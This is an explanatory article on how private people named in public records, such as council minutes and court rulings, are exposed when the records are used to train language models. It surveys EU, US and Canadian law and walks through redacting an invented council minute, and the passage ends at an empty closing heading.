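# Protecting private people named in public records used to train AI models

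## Why public records name private people

A public record is a document that the law requires a public body to publish or to hand over on request. Examples include council minutes, court rulings, official gazettes and administrative decisions. Developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gather these records in bulk and train models on them. The records exist to show how public bodies use their powers, but they also name many private individuals, meaning people with no public role in the matter the record describes. The following council minute is invented, but its contents are ordinary.

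> **Starrow District Council, Permits Committee, 14 March 2023**
>
> Item 7 (ref. P/2023/0417). Doreen Haskett, 12 Quarry Lane, Low Fenning, asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp at the front of the house. Mrs Haskett, a retired ferry pilot, says her husband lost the use of his legs in the harbour accident last October. Paul Wray, 14 Quarry Lane, objects that the ramp would narrow the shared path. Case officer K. Maddox recommends approval. Cllr Alan Birtles moves approval. The committee approves the permit, six votes to one.

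The full names are direct identifiers, which are details that identify one person on their own. A national identity number would be another. The street addresses are almost as specific, though at least two people live at 12 Quarry Lane. A stranger couldn't identify anyone from the reference number alone, but it leads to the council's file.

Other details are indirect identifiers, which many people share but which together can single someone out. There are many retired ferry pilots, but perhaps only one in the parish of Low Fenning. The minute omits Mr Haskett's first name, but his surname, marriage, injury and the harbour accident still identify him to anyone who read the local paper that autumn, and the date of the meeting gives the year. The ramp will also be visible from the street. "K. Maddox" is only an initial and a surname, but the job title and the council narrow it to one employee.

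Mrs Haskett is a private individual here, but Councillor Birtles is not, because voters need to know how he acts. Her old job is an incidental identifier, meaning a detail that identifies a private person and appears in a record even though the record's purpose does not depend on who that person is. The committee's decision would be just as clear if the record gave a different job. Her address is a harder case, because neighbours need to know where the ramp will stand before they can object to it.

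### The duties to publish

Some countries make openness the default. Under Finland's *Act on the Openness of Government Activities* (1999), in the Ministry of Justice's translation, official documents are in the public domain unless a statute provides otherwise. Finland's Municipalities Act, available in English on the legal database Finlex, also requires municipalities to publish the minutes of their main decision-making bodies online. The published minutes serve as legal notice of decisions, which any resident may challenge. The act treats residents as notified seven days after the minutes appear. They then have 14 days to ask for an administrative review, or 30 days to go to court if the decision must be challenged there. The act limits the personal data in the minutes to what notification requires, and the municipality must take that data off the network when the review period ends. The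 City of Helsinki's *Case and document administration Privacy policy* repeats both rules.

In Britain, the *Local Government Act 1972, Section 100C* (1972), in the version in force in April 2024, requires English councils to keep minutes open to inspection at their offices for six years. Welsh councils must publish them electronically and keep them accessible for the same period. Mrs Haskett's name would be online for six years in Wales, but only for some weeks in Finland, if the municipality judged it essential at all. In England, this section alone would not require the council to put her name online.

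The open court principle requires trials to be open to the public and, as Scassa (2019) explains in *Issues in Open Data*, mandates the publication of court and tribunal decisions so that people can check how judges reach them. Official gazettes give formal notice of laws and state announcements, and in many countries also of bankruptcies, estates and permits. Freedom-of-information laws give people access to unpublished records. In the United States, as the Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) explains, federal agencies must publish their procedural rules, make their opinions and policy statements available for inspection, and release other records promptly to "any person" who reasonably describes them, subject to nine exemptions.

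The extent of such a duty is open to dispute. For more than six weeks in the summer of 2015, Basildon Council in England displayed a planning statement about a traveller family on its website. Local Government Lawyer reported that the statement gave the whole family's names and ages, the location of their home and their disability needs, including mental health issues. The data protection regulator fined the council £150,000, according to the BBC's *Basildon Council fined £150,000 for traveller family data breach*. Development Finance Today reported that the council argued planning law obliged it to publish everything relating to an application, and that the regulator replied that planning rules could not override privacy rights and that publishing online was a choice. An inexperienced officer had overlooked the personal details, and the council had no procedure for a second check. A tribunal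 later heard the council's appeal, and SCL's *Monetary Penalty Notice Reduction on Appeal* (2018) records a lower penalty. Like the Hasketts, the family needed permission to build and had to explain their health to get it.

### Which people, and why

Council records name people who make applications and neighbours who object to them. *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (Campos, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review of software for processing such documents, notes that citizens' names, addresses and personal circumstances appear in licensing requests and debates over subsidies. Benefit recipients are also named, because an authority that grants money to a person has to record who received it and on what grounds.

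Court rulings name litigants because the judgment binds them, just as a decision to fine someone must identify who is being fined. Rulings also name witnesses and relatives because the judge has to explain the evidence. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (Ledberg and Thalén, 2025) uses 10,842 Swedish rulings on compulsory care for people with severe alcohol or drug problems. In these cases a municipal social board applies to the court, so the person facing care did not start the proceedings. Anyone may in principle request the rulings, which contain names, identity numbers and often sensitive details about the person and close relatives.

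Governments deliberately publish some personal information in registers. Scassa's examples include political donations, permit applications and land titles. Some governments also publish public servants' salaries by name and position. These lists include junior staff, who are also named in ordinary files as the people who handled a case or signed a letter.

The public could often judge a decision without knowing the name of the person involved. The Supreme Court's 1989 opinion quotes a Senate report as saying that it may be useful to know that harsh weather has raised the cost of public relief, but that the public does not need to know who received it. But taking people out of a record is awkward. *Open Data and Privacy* (Simperl, O'Hara and Gomer, 2020) notes that data about institutions is hard to separate from data about people, because the performance of a school or a prison depends partly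 on its pupils or prisoners. Similarly, if a committee allows a ramp because of the condition of Mr Haskett's legs, a record of its reason is also a record of his condition.

### De-identification, anonymisation and pseudonymisation

De-identification is the general term for removing or altering identifiers, however much protection this provides. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with stand-ins, but someone with additional information, such as a list of codes, can still link them to the person. Anonymisation is de-identification that leaves nobody identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used.

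| Item 7, rewritten | What it is | Who could still identify the Hasketts |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicant A311 asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp", with a list at the council matching A311 to Doreen Haskett | Pseudonymised | The council, and anyone who obtains the list |
| "[Name], [address], a retired ferry pilot, states that her husband lost the use of his legs in the harbour accident of last October" | De-identified, not anonymised | Neighbours, former colleagues, readers of the local paper |
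| "A resident asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp. A neighbour objects. The committee approves the permit, six votes to one." | Perhaps anonymised | Anyone who can match it to the original minute |

The second version shows why deleting names is not enough. The Supreme Court made the same point about disciplinary summaries at the US Air Force Academy, which the academy had posted on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually without names. Other details could still identify a cadet, and the Court held that this risk must be judged from the viewpoint of fellow cadets and staff as well as of the general public. People in Low Fenning could likewise recognize the Hasketts from details other than their names.

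The third version contains nothing that looks like an identifier, but it may fail too. If Starrow's minutes are still on the web, a search for a wheelchair ramp and a vote of six to one could bring up the page with the names. Whether a text is anonymous therefore depends partly on what other information is available, and can change after the text is released. Writers also use the word loosely. Simperl and colleagues call anonymisation "a reversible operation", but on the stricter definition, a text was never anonymous if someone can readily recover a name from it.

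Definitions of personal data cover both kinds of identifier. Finland's data protection act for criminal matters, for example, covers information relating "directly or indirectly" to an identifiable person. Such wording is hard to apply line by line. For *CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators marked everything in 120 real Portuguese council minutes that could directly or indirectly identify someone, and they agreed only moderately. The team thought this was probably because categories such as occupation lacked clear definitions. Mrs Haskett's years as a ferry pilot would fall under occupation.

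### Why developers want these records

A language model is trained on a very large body of text, called the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes how software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and how the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the training text reads "Doreen Haskett, 12 Quarry" and the next word is "Lane". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "Lane" a probability of 0.2, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6; at 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.2. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how minutes are worded, but training rewards a correct prediction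 of Mrs Haskett's address exactly as it rewards one of grammar, and models sometimes memorise passages.

Public records appeal to AI developers in large part because they carry less copyright risk than most text on the web, which usually belongs to somebody. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits and takedowns over the use of web text, including the withdrawal of GEITje, a Dutch model, after complaints about its training data. In the United States, works by federal employees are in the public domain, and *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) cites the statute behind that rule and a 2020 Supreme Court decision on official edicts. The rules differ in other countries, and using a record that is free of copyright can still violate someone's privacy.

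Developers also want official text for its style, since training on council letters helps a model draft them. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models whose developers sought out institutional and official text because they expected public administrations to use the models.

Developers training models in smaller languages may have little text to use besides public records. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was hard to assemble enough lawful text outside English, and that municipal council documents became the largest Dutch source. The pressure to use records full of local names is thus probably strongest in the languages with the fewest speakers, where a name and an occupation may also match the fewest people.

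### Practical obscurity

One objection is that all of this information was already public. The Supreme Court faced that argument in *Reporters Committee*. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal-history summaries, or "rap sheets", of four members of the Medico family. The FBI released three after the men had died but refused to release the fourth, Charles Medico's. The requesters argued that his privacy interest in the summary approached zero because each arrest or conviction on a rap sheet is normally public record somewhere.

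The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The government called the protection that scattered files give "practical obscurity". The facts are open to anyone, but finding them takes so much effort that hardly anyone does. An earlier decision had stated that privacy interests "fade" once information is on the public record, and the Court stressed that word to show that those interests need not disappear.

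The ruling interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it governs what an agency must release, not what a company may collect. A rap sheet is also sorted by person, while a public-record corpus, a collection of public records assembled as text for training or testing language models, usually is not. This second difference matters less than it seems, because anyone holding the files can search them for "Haskett" in seconds. Along with the permit, they may find a compensation ruling from the harbour accident that no reader of Starrow's minutes would have thought to look for.

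Two cases in Scassa's account show how people react when public records no longer take effort to find. After the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, a newspaper turned public registry data into an online map of gun-permit holders in two New York counties. The map infuriated both residents who had permits and residents who didn't, although the registry had long been open to anyone who asked. In Canada, courts and the legal portal CanLII put decisions online but keep search engines from indexing them. A site based in Romania copied the decisions, let search engines index them, and offered to delete people's information for a fee. A Canadian court ordered it to remove the decisions that contained personal information.

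But obscurity also makes public records harder to use. *CitiLink* (2026) presents a platform for searching the minutes of six Portuguese municipalities, built because citizens and journalists struggle with long documents in bureaucratic language. Its demonstration uses manually anonymised minutes to try to make the council easy to find without exposing residents.

### Where harm can arise

The Hasketts' personal details can be exposed through the corpus, the model, or the original minute on Starrow's website. If the developer shares the corpus, every recipient can search it, and it can still contain the details after a rule like Finland's has removed them from the municipality's own site. The model may reveal the address or the injury to a user who has never seen the minute, or attach them to the wrong Haskett. The original minute stays on Starrow's website whatever the developer does to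 the copy, and a reader can use it to find the names missing from a cleaned version. If Starrow takes the minute down, the copies in the corpus remain, and a model already trained on them does not change.

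## Whether being public makes a record free to use for training

A developer who copies Starrow's minutes can answer any complaint by pointing out that the council published them first. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The law made the minute public, so anyone may read it.
2. Anyone who may read a text may also copy it and run software over it.
3. Nobody can expect privacy in facts that anyone may read.
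4. A copy in a training corpus exposes nothing that the council's website did not expose already.

If all of this is true, the developer has no obligation to the Hasketts and can leave their names in, just as one Greek corpus keeps the names of the people in its records.

Sometimes the publication itself is unlawful. For example, a developer who scraped Basildon Council's website in the summer of 2015 would have taken data that the council had no right to publish. Most public records are published lawfully, and the dispute is about what other people may do with them afterward.

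### Purpose, context and aggregation

Copying personal data from a public record to train a model conflicts with purpose limitation, the principle that whoever holds personal data should use it only for the purpose that justified collecting it, or for a compatible one. Starrow printed "12 Quarry Lane" so that neighbours could object to the ramp and residents could check the vote, and training a chatbot serves neither purpose.

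Records are usually published without conditions, which makes it hard to show that they were published for a limited purpose. People who request records under the US Freedom of Information Act need not say why, and a Low Fenning resident who reads the minutes out of nosiness breaks no rule. A limited purpose is clearest where a statute also says when publication must end. Finland's requirement to take down municipal minutes would make little sense if legislators had meant the data for every later use. A permanent public archive is much weaker evidence of a limited purpose.

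The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that public facts can still carry privacy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, from a 2004 article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), privacy means that information moves in line with the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. She describes each movement by the person concerned, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. In the Starrow minute, the council tells residents about Mr Haskett's injury because the committee needs a reason for its decision. In a training corpus, the man and the injury are the same, but the recipient is a company and the terms have no connection with the ramp. Nissenbaum would see a possible breach even though every fact was already public.

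She favors existing norms by default, but accepts that a new practice can override them if it serves the aims of the setting better. A model that helped residents understand council decisions might qualify. People also disagree about what the norms of a public record are. Someone who thinks anyone may use a public record for any reason will see no breach in training, and the theory can't settle that disagreement by itself.

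Even if each record is already public, collecting copies of them can expose something new. Suppose that the minute gives the Hasketts' address and Mr Haskett's injury, a court ruling gives the compensation he received for the harbour accident, and a gazette notice names Mrs Haskett as heir to her late sister. Each public body disclosed one thing for its own reason. Someone with all three records knows that a disabled man and his wife, at a known address, have recently come into money. That would be useful to a fraudster, and no public body decided to publish it. The US Supreme Court had a similar concern about rap sheets. The concern applies fully to a searchable corpus, but it applies to a trained model only so far as the model has memorised the records or can look them up.

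### The case for leaving names in

Defenders of open records have better arguments than that the records are already public. Outsiders can notice that a councillor's relatives keep getting permits only if the records name the applicants. Researchers need access too, as the Swedish work on compulsory-care rulings shows. Journalists also scrape official websites, so a rule against bulk copying would restrict them as well as AI companies.

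These arguments show that people must be able to find the original record, but they are weaker support for the idea that a language model must be trained on the names. A reporter tracing permits needs a database that returns the actual meeting minutes, since a model might attach the permit to the wrong person named Haskett. Researchers have a stronger claim to the names when the names are part of what they are studying, such as when they test software that finds names.

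Income tax data is public in Finland. A publisher printed the figures for about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, and a partner company sent a person's figures by text message to anyone who supplied the name. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that data protection law still applied, because a general exception for published information would largely deprive the law of its effect. The court left room for an exemption for journalism. The Finnish authorities later prohibited the mass publication, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that the public's interest in access to tax data did not imply an interest in bulk distribution of the raw figures without any analysis. A developer who shares a training corpus with the names left in comes close to mass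 publication of this kind, though training a model is not the same thing.

### Published data under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exception for published data. It covers the processing of any information relating to an identifiable living person, including collecting and storing it. Article 14 lists what an organisation must tell people when it got their data from somebody else, including whether the data came from publicly accessible sources, so the drafters evidently expected the law to cover such sources. EU countries can make exceptions for journalism and research, so a newspaper or a university may have more freedom than a company with the same files.

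The Open Data Directive (2019) requires EU countries to let people reuse public-sector documents, including for profit. But it does not override data protection law, and it excludes documents, or parts of them, to which national rules restrict access in order to protect personal data. An open licence on a council's data portal therefore settles the copyright question but not whether the GDPR allows the reuse. The directive may be repealed as part of a wider rewriting of EU digital law, since the title of the draft law in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) includes its repeal.

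The CJEU weighed public access against privacy in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about Latvian drivers' penalty points for traffic offences. Latvia's road safety directorate kept the points in a register and disclosed them to anyone who asked, without requiring a reason. It also supplied them to companies for reuse. A driver known as B challenged the law allowing the disclosures, and Latvia's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU for guidance on the GDPR and the predecessor of the Open Data Directive.

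The Latvian government argued that disclosure improved road safety. According to the CJEU's *EU data protection law precludes Latvian legislation* (2021), the court accepted road safety as a legitimate public aim but found no proof that disclosure was necessary, since Latvia had many less intrusive methods. Disclosure could also expose drivers to disapproval and stigma. Given how sensitive the data were, the court held that the drivers' rights outweighed both the public's interest in access to official documents and freedom of information. For the same reasons, Latvia could not pass the data to companies for reuse.

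The ruling concerns what a state may disclose, and it depends heavily on the sensitivity of penalty points, so a court might well treat a permit applicant's name differently. The ruling still undermines the idea that a public register is safe to copy simply because a statute made it public. The CJEU also refused to let the Latvian court keep the law in effect for the period before its judgment, so a company could not rely on the statute even for that period.

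Court records that contain data on criminal convictions or offences are also subject to Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows such data to be processed only under the control of an official authority or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. A company that collects criminal rulings therefore needs such a law, whatever its commercial reasons. The CJEU decided that Article 10 also covers penalty points, although Latvia classed them as administrative.

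### Scraping public records for AI

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed AI developers directly in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines define scraping as using automated tools to extract and store information from publicly available web services, and give public registers and open-data portals as the first examples. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) points out that the guidelines also cover those who acquire a dataset that another organisation scraped.

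These guidelines are a consultation draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines cover only scraping by private entities, so they do not explain how the GDPR applies to a ministry that builds a corpus, though the ministry must still follow it. Public authorities carrying out their official tasks also cannot use the legal basis that companies usually rely on.

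That basis is legitimate interest. Every controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, needs a legal ground for doing so, and asking permission from everyone named in millions of minutes is hardly practical. The EDPB sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest.
- The processing of personal data is necessary for that interest.
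- The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not take precedence over it.

Suppose a company wants a model that drafts council letters. It can easily name a legitimate interest, but necessity will be harder to show. The model has to learn how minutes report an objection, and it could learn that as well from an invented neighbour as from the real Paul Wray. If the company could easily have replaced the names, it will struggle to argue that it needed them. The EDPB suggests measures that would reduce the use of such data. Before collecting anything, a controller could consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, and exclude websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards, it could filter the text and, where feasible, replace, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains.

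The balancing test applies to data that has passed the necessity test. Mrs Haskett's address reveals less than her husband's injury, and neither of them would expect a chatbot to repeat it. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* concludes that controllers are much more likely to pass the balancing test if they filter and pseudonymise the data, publish lists of what they scrape, offer opt-outs and take steps against memorisation. Corpus builders therefore have a practical reason to document how they clean their data, although safeguards can't make up for failing the necessity test.

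A company must also inform the people whose data it collects. It may skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* stresses that the company must assess this for each dataset, considering how old the data are and how many people they concern. If it skips the notices, it must publish detailed information on its website, including as complete a list of sources as possible. Companies that build public-record corpora should find this easier than those that crawl the web generally, because they usually know which councils and courts their text came from.

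The EDPB also recommends using reliable sources and timestamps to keep the data accurate. Official records usually come from a reliable source, but they go out of date. If a higher court clears someone, the earlier ruling remains in the corpus unless the builder replaces it.

#### Sensitive details

The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, ethnic origin, political opinions and a few other subjects. A controller needs both an ordinary legal basis and a specific exception to process it. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. That exception would be hard to apply to Mr Haskett, because his wife described his condition to the committee and the council published it.

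Anyone who scrapes text in bulk will collect sensitive details by accident. The EDPB's proposed answer comes from a case about search engines, *GC and Others* (2019), in which four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them. The CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to act when a person asked it to remove a link, but it did not have to check the whole web in advance.

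The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can also cover "incidental and residual" collection by a scraper that has taken measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of sensitive data, but it wants each case analysed separately. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Google can remove a link but a developer can't easily remove a fact that a model has learned. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting this, and that a controller may not know everything it has collected, but criticizes the draft because its requirements don't always allow for those limits.

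The complaint is fair for a general web crawl, but the builder of a public-record corpus chooses its sources and can read a sample. Council minutes rarely mention anyone's health, so the reference to Mr Haskett's injury could plausibly count as incidental. But every document in a collection of compulsory-care rulings concerns someone's addiction, so its builder could hardly call the sensitive data residual and would need another exception.

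### Personal data for one holder but not another

A builder might try to avoid these duties by replacing names with codes and passing on only the coded text. Whether that works depends on whose ability to identify the people in the text counts. The CJEU considered this in a dispute over the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

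The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) reports the judgment of 4 September 2025, which makes three points that matter to corpus builders:

- **Opinions belong to their authors.** A personal opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that it relates to that person, without any further analysis of its content or effects. Mr Wray's objection to the ramp would therefore be information about Mr Wray.
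- **Identifiability can differ between holders.** Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, although it remains so for an organisation that can reverse the coding.
- **The first holder must still inform people.** For this duty, the court looks at the data from the controller's side at the time of collection. The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte before it sent anything, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

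The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's. The legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) had already seen signs of a "functional" definition emerging in EU law. In *It's nothing personal* (2025), Lewis Silkin expects the ruling to help AI developers that receive large datasets from third parties, provided they lack the means to re-identify anyone. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 addresses the separate question of whether a model trained on the data is itself anonymous.

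This argument is weaker for public records. Deloitte had no public copy of the comments with names attached, but anyone with Starrow's coded minutes can look for the originals online. A 2024 ruling on a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office suggests how the CJEU would view that search. The release did not name the person it accused of wrongdoing, but the court found that the effort of searching the web for the person "does not appear to be in any way disproportionate" (quoted in Keller and Heckman, 2025). The court relied on the curiosity that news of fraud attracts. A minute about a wheelchair ramp would attract less, but finding it would take even less work if it is still online. A recipient has a better argument when the original is no longer online or never was, as with court rulings that people must request one at a time.

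### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to make the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. Supporters thought this would fix a definition that had grown to cover almost everything. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames the data protection authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything". The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, and the head of the EDPS warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

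The member states have so far sided with the authorities. Their draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

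The matter is not settled, because Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* (2025) notes. Tar (2026), in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, reported that members of Parliament saw a first draft report on 13 July, with talks on amendments to follow after the summer. Parliament had yet to agree its position when the Council settled its own, and the final negotiations could not start until it did. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, who welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue. For now, a corpus builder should work from the existing definition as the CJEU interprets it.

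The Council's position also includes a new Article 88bis, which could matter more to developers. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb criticizes the article, arguing that it would automatically presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data in the context of AI. The group considers the article's references to the right to object and to technical safeguards empty, because those duties apply anyway. White describes the same changes more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground for processing and the need for safeguards. If noyb is right and the article becomes law, the balancing test would do much less to protect people like the Hasketts.

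How purpose limitation applies to training on public records is also unsettled. In April, Newman (2026) reported in *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs’ guidelines* that the EU's data protection authorities planned guidance by the end of the year on the further use of data by AI models. That guidance could clarify when training is compatible with the purpose of a public record.

### The United States

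American law protects people named in government records mostly at the point when an agency decides whether to release them. The Freedom of Information Act has two main privacy exemptions. Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files whose disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Exemption 7(C) covers law-enforcement records, such as Charles Medico's rap sheet, and is easier for an agency to use because it requires only that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to cause an unwarranted invasion. Under both exemptions, the agency weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in learning what the government does.

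These exemptions do not cover courts, Congress or local councils, which follow other rules. The exemptions also put no conditions on a document after its release. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court observed that information belongs to the general public once an agency discloses it. If an agency forgets to black out a person's name, the act gives that person no claim against a developer who copies the document.

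State consumer privacy laws don't protect personal information in public records either. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business what personal information it holds about them and demand that it delete what it collected from them. But the act excludes "publicly available" information, including information lawfully made available from federal, state or local government records. Virginia's law has a similar exclusion. If Starrow were in California, Mrs Haskett could not use the act to have her address removed from a training corpus.

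As passed in 2018, California's privacy act did not exempt government records used for a purpose incompatible with the one the government kept them for. This limit was close to European purpose limitation, but legislators removed it in 2019, before the act took effect. The act may still protect some inferences drawn from public records. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general said that inferences a business uses to build a profile of someone can be personal information even if the underlying facts were public.

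Special statutes cover a few kinds of record. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act limits the disclosure and resale of names and addresses from state motor-vehicle records, but its definition of personal information excludes driving violations. The Act therefore doesn't restrict disclosure of the kind of information that the CJEU found too sensitive to disclose in Latvia.

The Constitution gives the "already public" argument its strongest legal support. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a reporter learned the name of a murdered rape victim from court papers, and a television station broadcast it. Her father sued under a Georgia law that banned such publication. The Supreme Court held that the state could not punish the accurate publication of a name from open court records, and that states wishing to protect privacy should keep the information out of those records. The decision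 protected a news report, and training a model is not clearly the same kind of act. But the decision suggests why American legislators hesitate to regulate the use of public records, and why protecting privacy depends so much on the clerk who prepares the document.

### Canada

Canada combines the two approaches. Its federal privacy law for businesses generally requires consent, but regulations from 2001 waive it for personal information in public registries and court records if the use relates directly to the purpose for which the information appears there. In 2017, the Federal Court ruled that this exception did not cover the Romanian site that republished Canadian rulings and charged people for removal, because it saw no direct connection between that business and the purpose of open courts. The court also rejected the site's claim to be journalism.

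The developer of a tool for researching case law would have a reasonable argument under this rule, and a stronger one than the developer of a general chatbot that happened to learn litigants' names. The rule raises the same question as Nissenbaum's theory, but a judge would have to decide how direct the connection must be.

| Regime | Does publication free the data? | What a corpus builder must do |
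|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Show a legal basis, usually legitimate interest; collect only the personal data it needs; tell people, or publish a notice and sources; find a specific exception for sensitive data and legal authority for criminal data |
| United States | Mostly, if a government body released it lawfully | Check that the release was lawful; follow special statutes, such as the one on driver records; expect few duties under state consumer privacy laws |
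| Canada | Only for uses directly related to the record's purpose | Show that direct relation, or get consent |

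## Deciding what to remove and marking it by hand

Under the GDPR, a company should use only the personal data it needs, so somebody has to go through Starrow's minutes and decide which personal details are needed. A natural first step is to list types of data, such as names, home addresses, dates of birth, identity numbers and bank accounts. A new clerk or a computer program can follow such a list.

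Deciding what to remove is harder when one name appears in two roles. Suppose Councillor Alan Birtles moves approval of the ramp in item 7, and in item 12 the council fines Alan Birtles for dumping rubble on a grass verge. His name should stay in item 7, where he acts as a councillor, but should normally be removed from item 12, where he is a resident who broke a rule. If he had used a council lorry, the fine would also concern his office, and his name should stay. A rule that removes all names would delete both mentions, and a list of exempt councillors would keep both.

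AOC, a public consortium that provides digital services to local authorities in Catalonia, makes the same distinction for council minutes. It keeps the names of elected officials but hides those of people the council penalises. Similarly, a date of birth usually has to be removed, while the date of an administrative act must stay public. Finding names and dates with software is therefore not enough, because some of them have to stay. In their review of tools for council records, Campos and colleagues list among the uses of such software both anonymisation, which removes names, and the tracking of political accountability, which depends on keeping them.

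### Four questions about each detail

A corpus builder can replace the list with four questions:

1. In what role does the person appear in this matter? Someone who votes or decides for a public body answers for it by name. An applicant, an objector, a witness or a person facing a penalty does not.
2. Does the corpus need the detail for its purpose?
3. How much harm could the detail do? Health, criminal offences, debts and anything about children call for the most caution.
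4. Could the details that remain still single someone out when a reader combines them?

A public role justifies keeping only the details of the public act. Councillor Birtles's name stays beside his vote, but his role is no reason to keep his home address or his hip operation. Need depends on what the corpus is for, so a team studying how councils treat disabled applicants may keep more about the ramp than a company whose model drafts letters. Sensitivity affects how much of a needed detail to keep. The committee approved the ramp because of Mr Haskett's injury, and the corpus builder can keep that reason in a much less revealing form. The question about singling out applies to the whole item, so it has to come last.

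The table applies these questions to item 7, for a company that wants its model to learn how councils write and decide.

| In the minute | In the corpus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starrow District Council, Permits Committee | Keep | It is a public body |
| 14 March 2023 | "March 2023" | The exact day adds little for the model, and it helps a stranger find the original |
| Ref. P/2023/0417 | Remove | It leads straight to the council's file |
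| Doreen Haskett; Mrs Haskett | "A resident" | She is an applicant, and the decision reads the same without her name |
| 12 Quarry Lane, Low Fenning | Remove | Neighbours needed the address, but the model does not |
| A wheelchair ramp at the front of the house | Keep | It is what the committee decided about |
| A retired ferry pilot | Remove | The decision does not depend on it, and it may fit only one person in the parish |
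| Her husband lost the use of his legs in the harbour accident last October | "A member of the household uses a wheelchair" | The committee's reason has to survive, but the marriage, the accident and the month do not |
| Paul Wray, 14 Quarry Lane | "A neighbour" | He is a private objector |
| The ramp would narrow the shared path | Keep | The committee had to weigh this objection |
| Case officer K. Maddox | "The case officer" | The job explains the recommendation without the name |
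| Cllr Alan Birtles moves approval | Keep | He acts as an elected official |
| Six votes to one | Keep | It is the result |

The item now reads:

> **Starrow District Council, Permits Committee, March 2023**
>
> A resident asks for a permit to build a wheelchair ramp at the front of the house. A member of the household uses a wheelchair. A neighbour objects that the ramp would narrow the shared path. The case officer recommends approval. Cllr Alan Birtles moves approval. The committee approves the permit, six votes to one.

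A model can learn as much about the form of a council decision from this version as from the original. Also deleting the sentence about the wheelchair would be safer for the Hasketts, but a model trained on enough minutes edited that way would learn that committees grant permits without giving reasons.

Councillor Birtles's name is the most debatable entry in the table. His role allows the name to stay but doesn't require it. The name is still personal data under the GDPR, and a builder who wants only the style of council minutes could replace it too, unless the model is also supposed to answer questions about how councillors voted. Removing "Low Fenning" makes the house with the ramp much harder to identify, because several houses in the district may have got a ramp that month, but probably only one in the parish did.

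### The American list and the French rule

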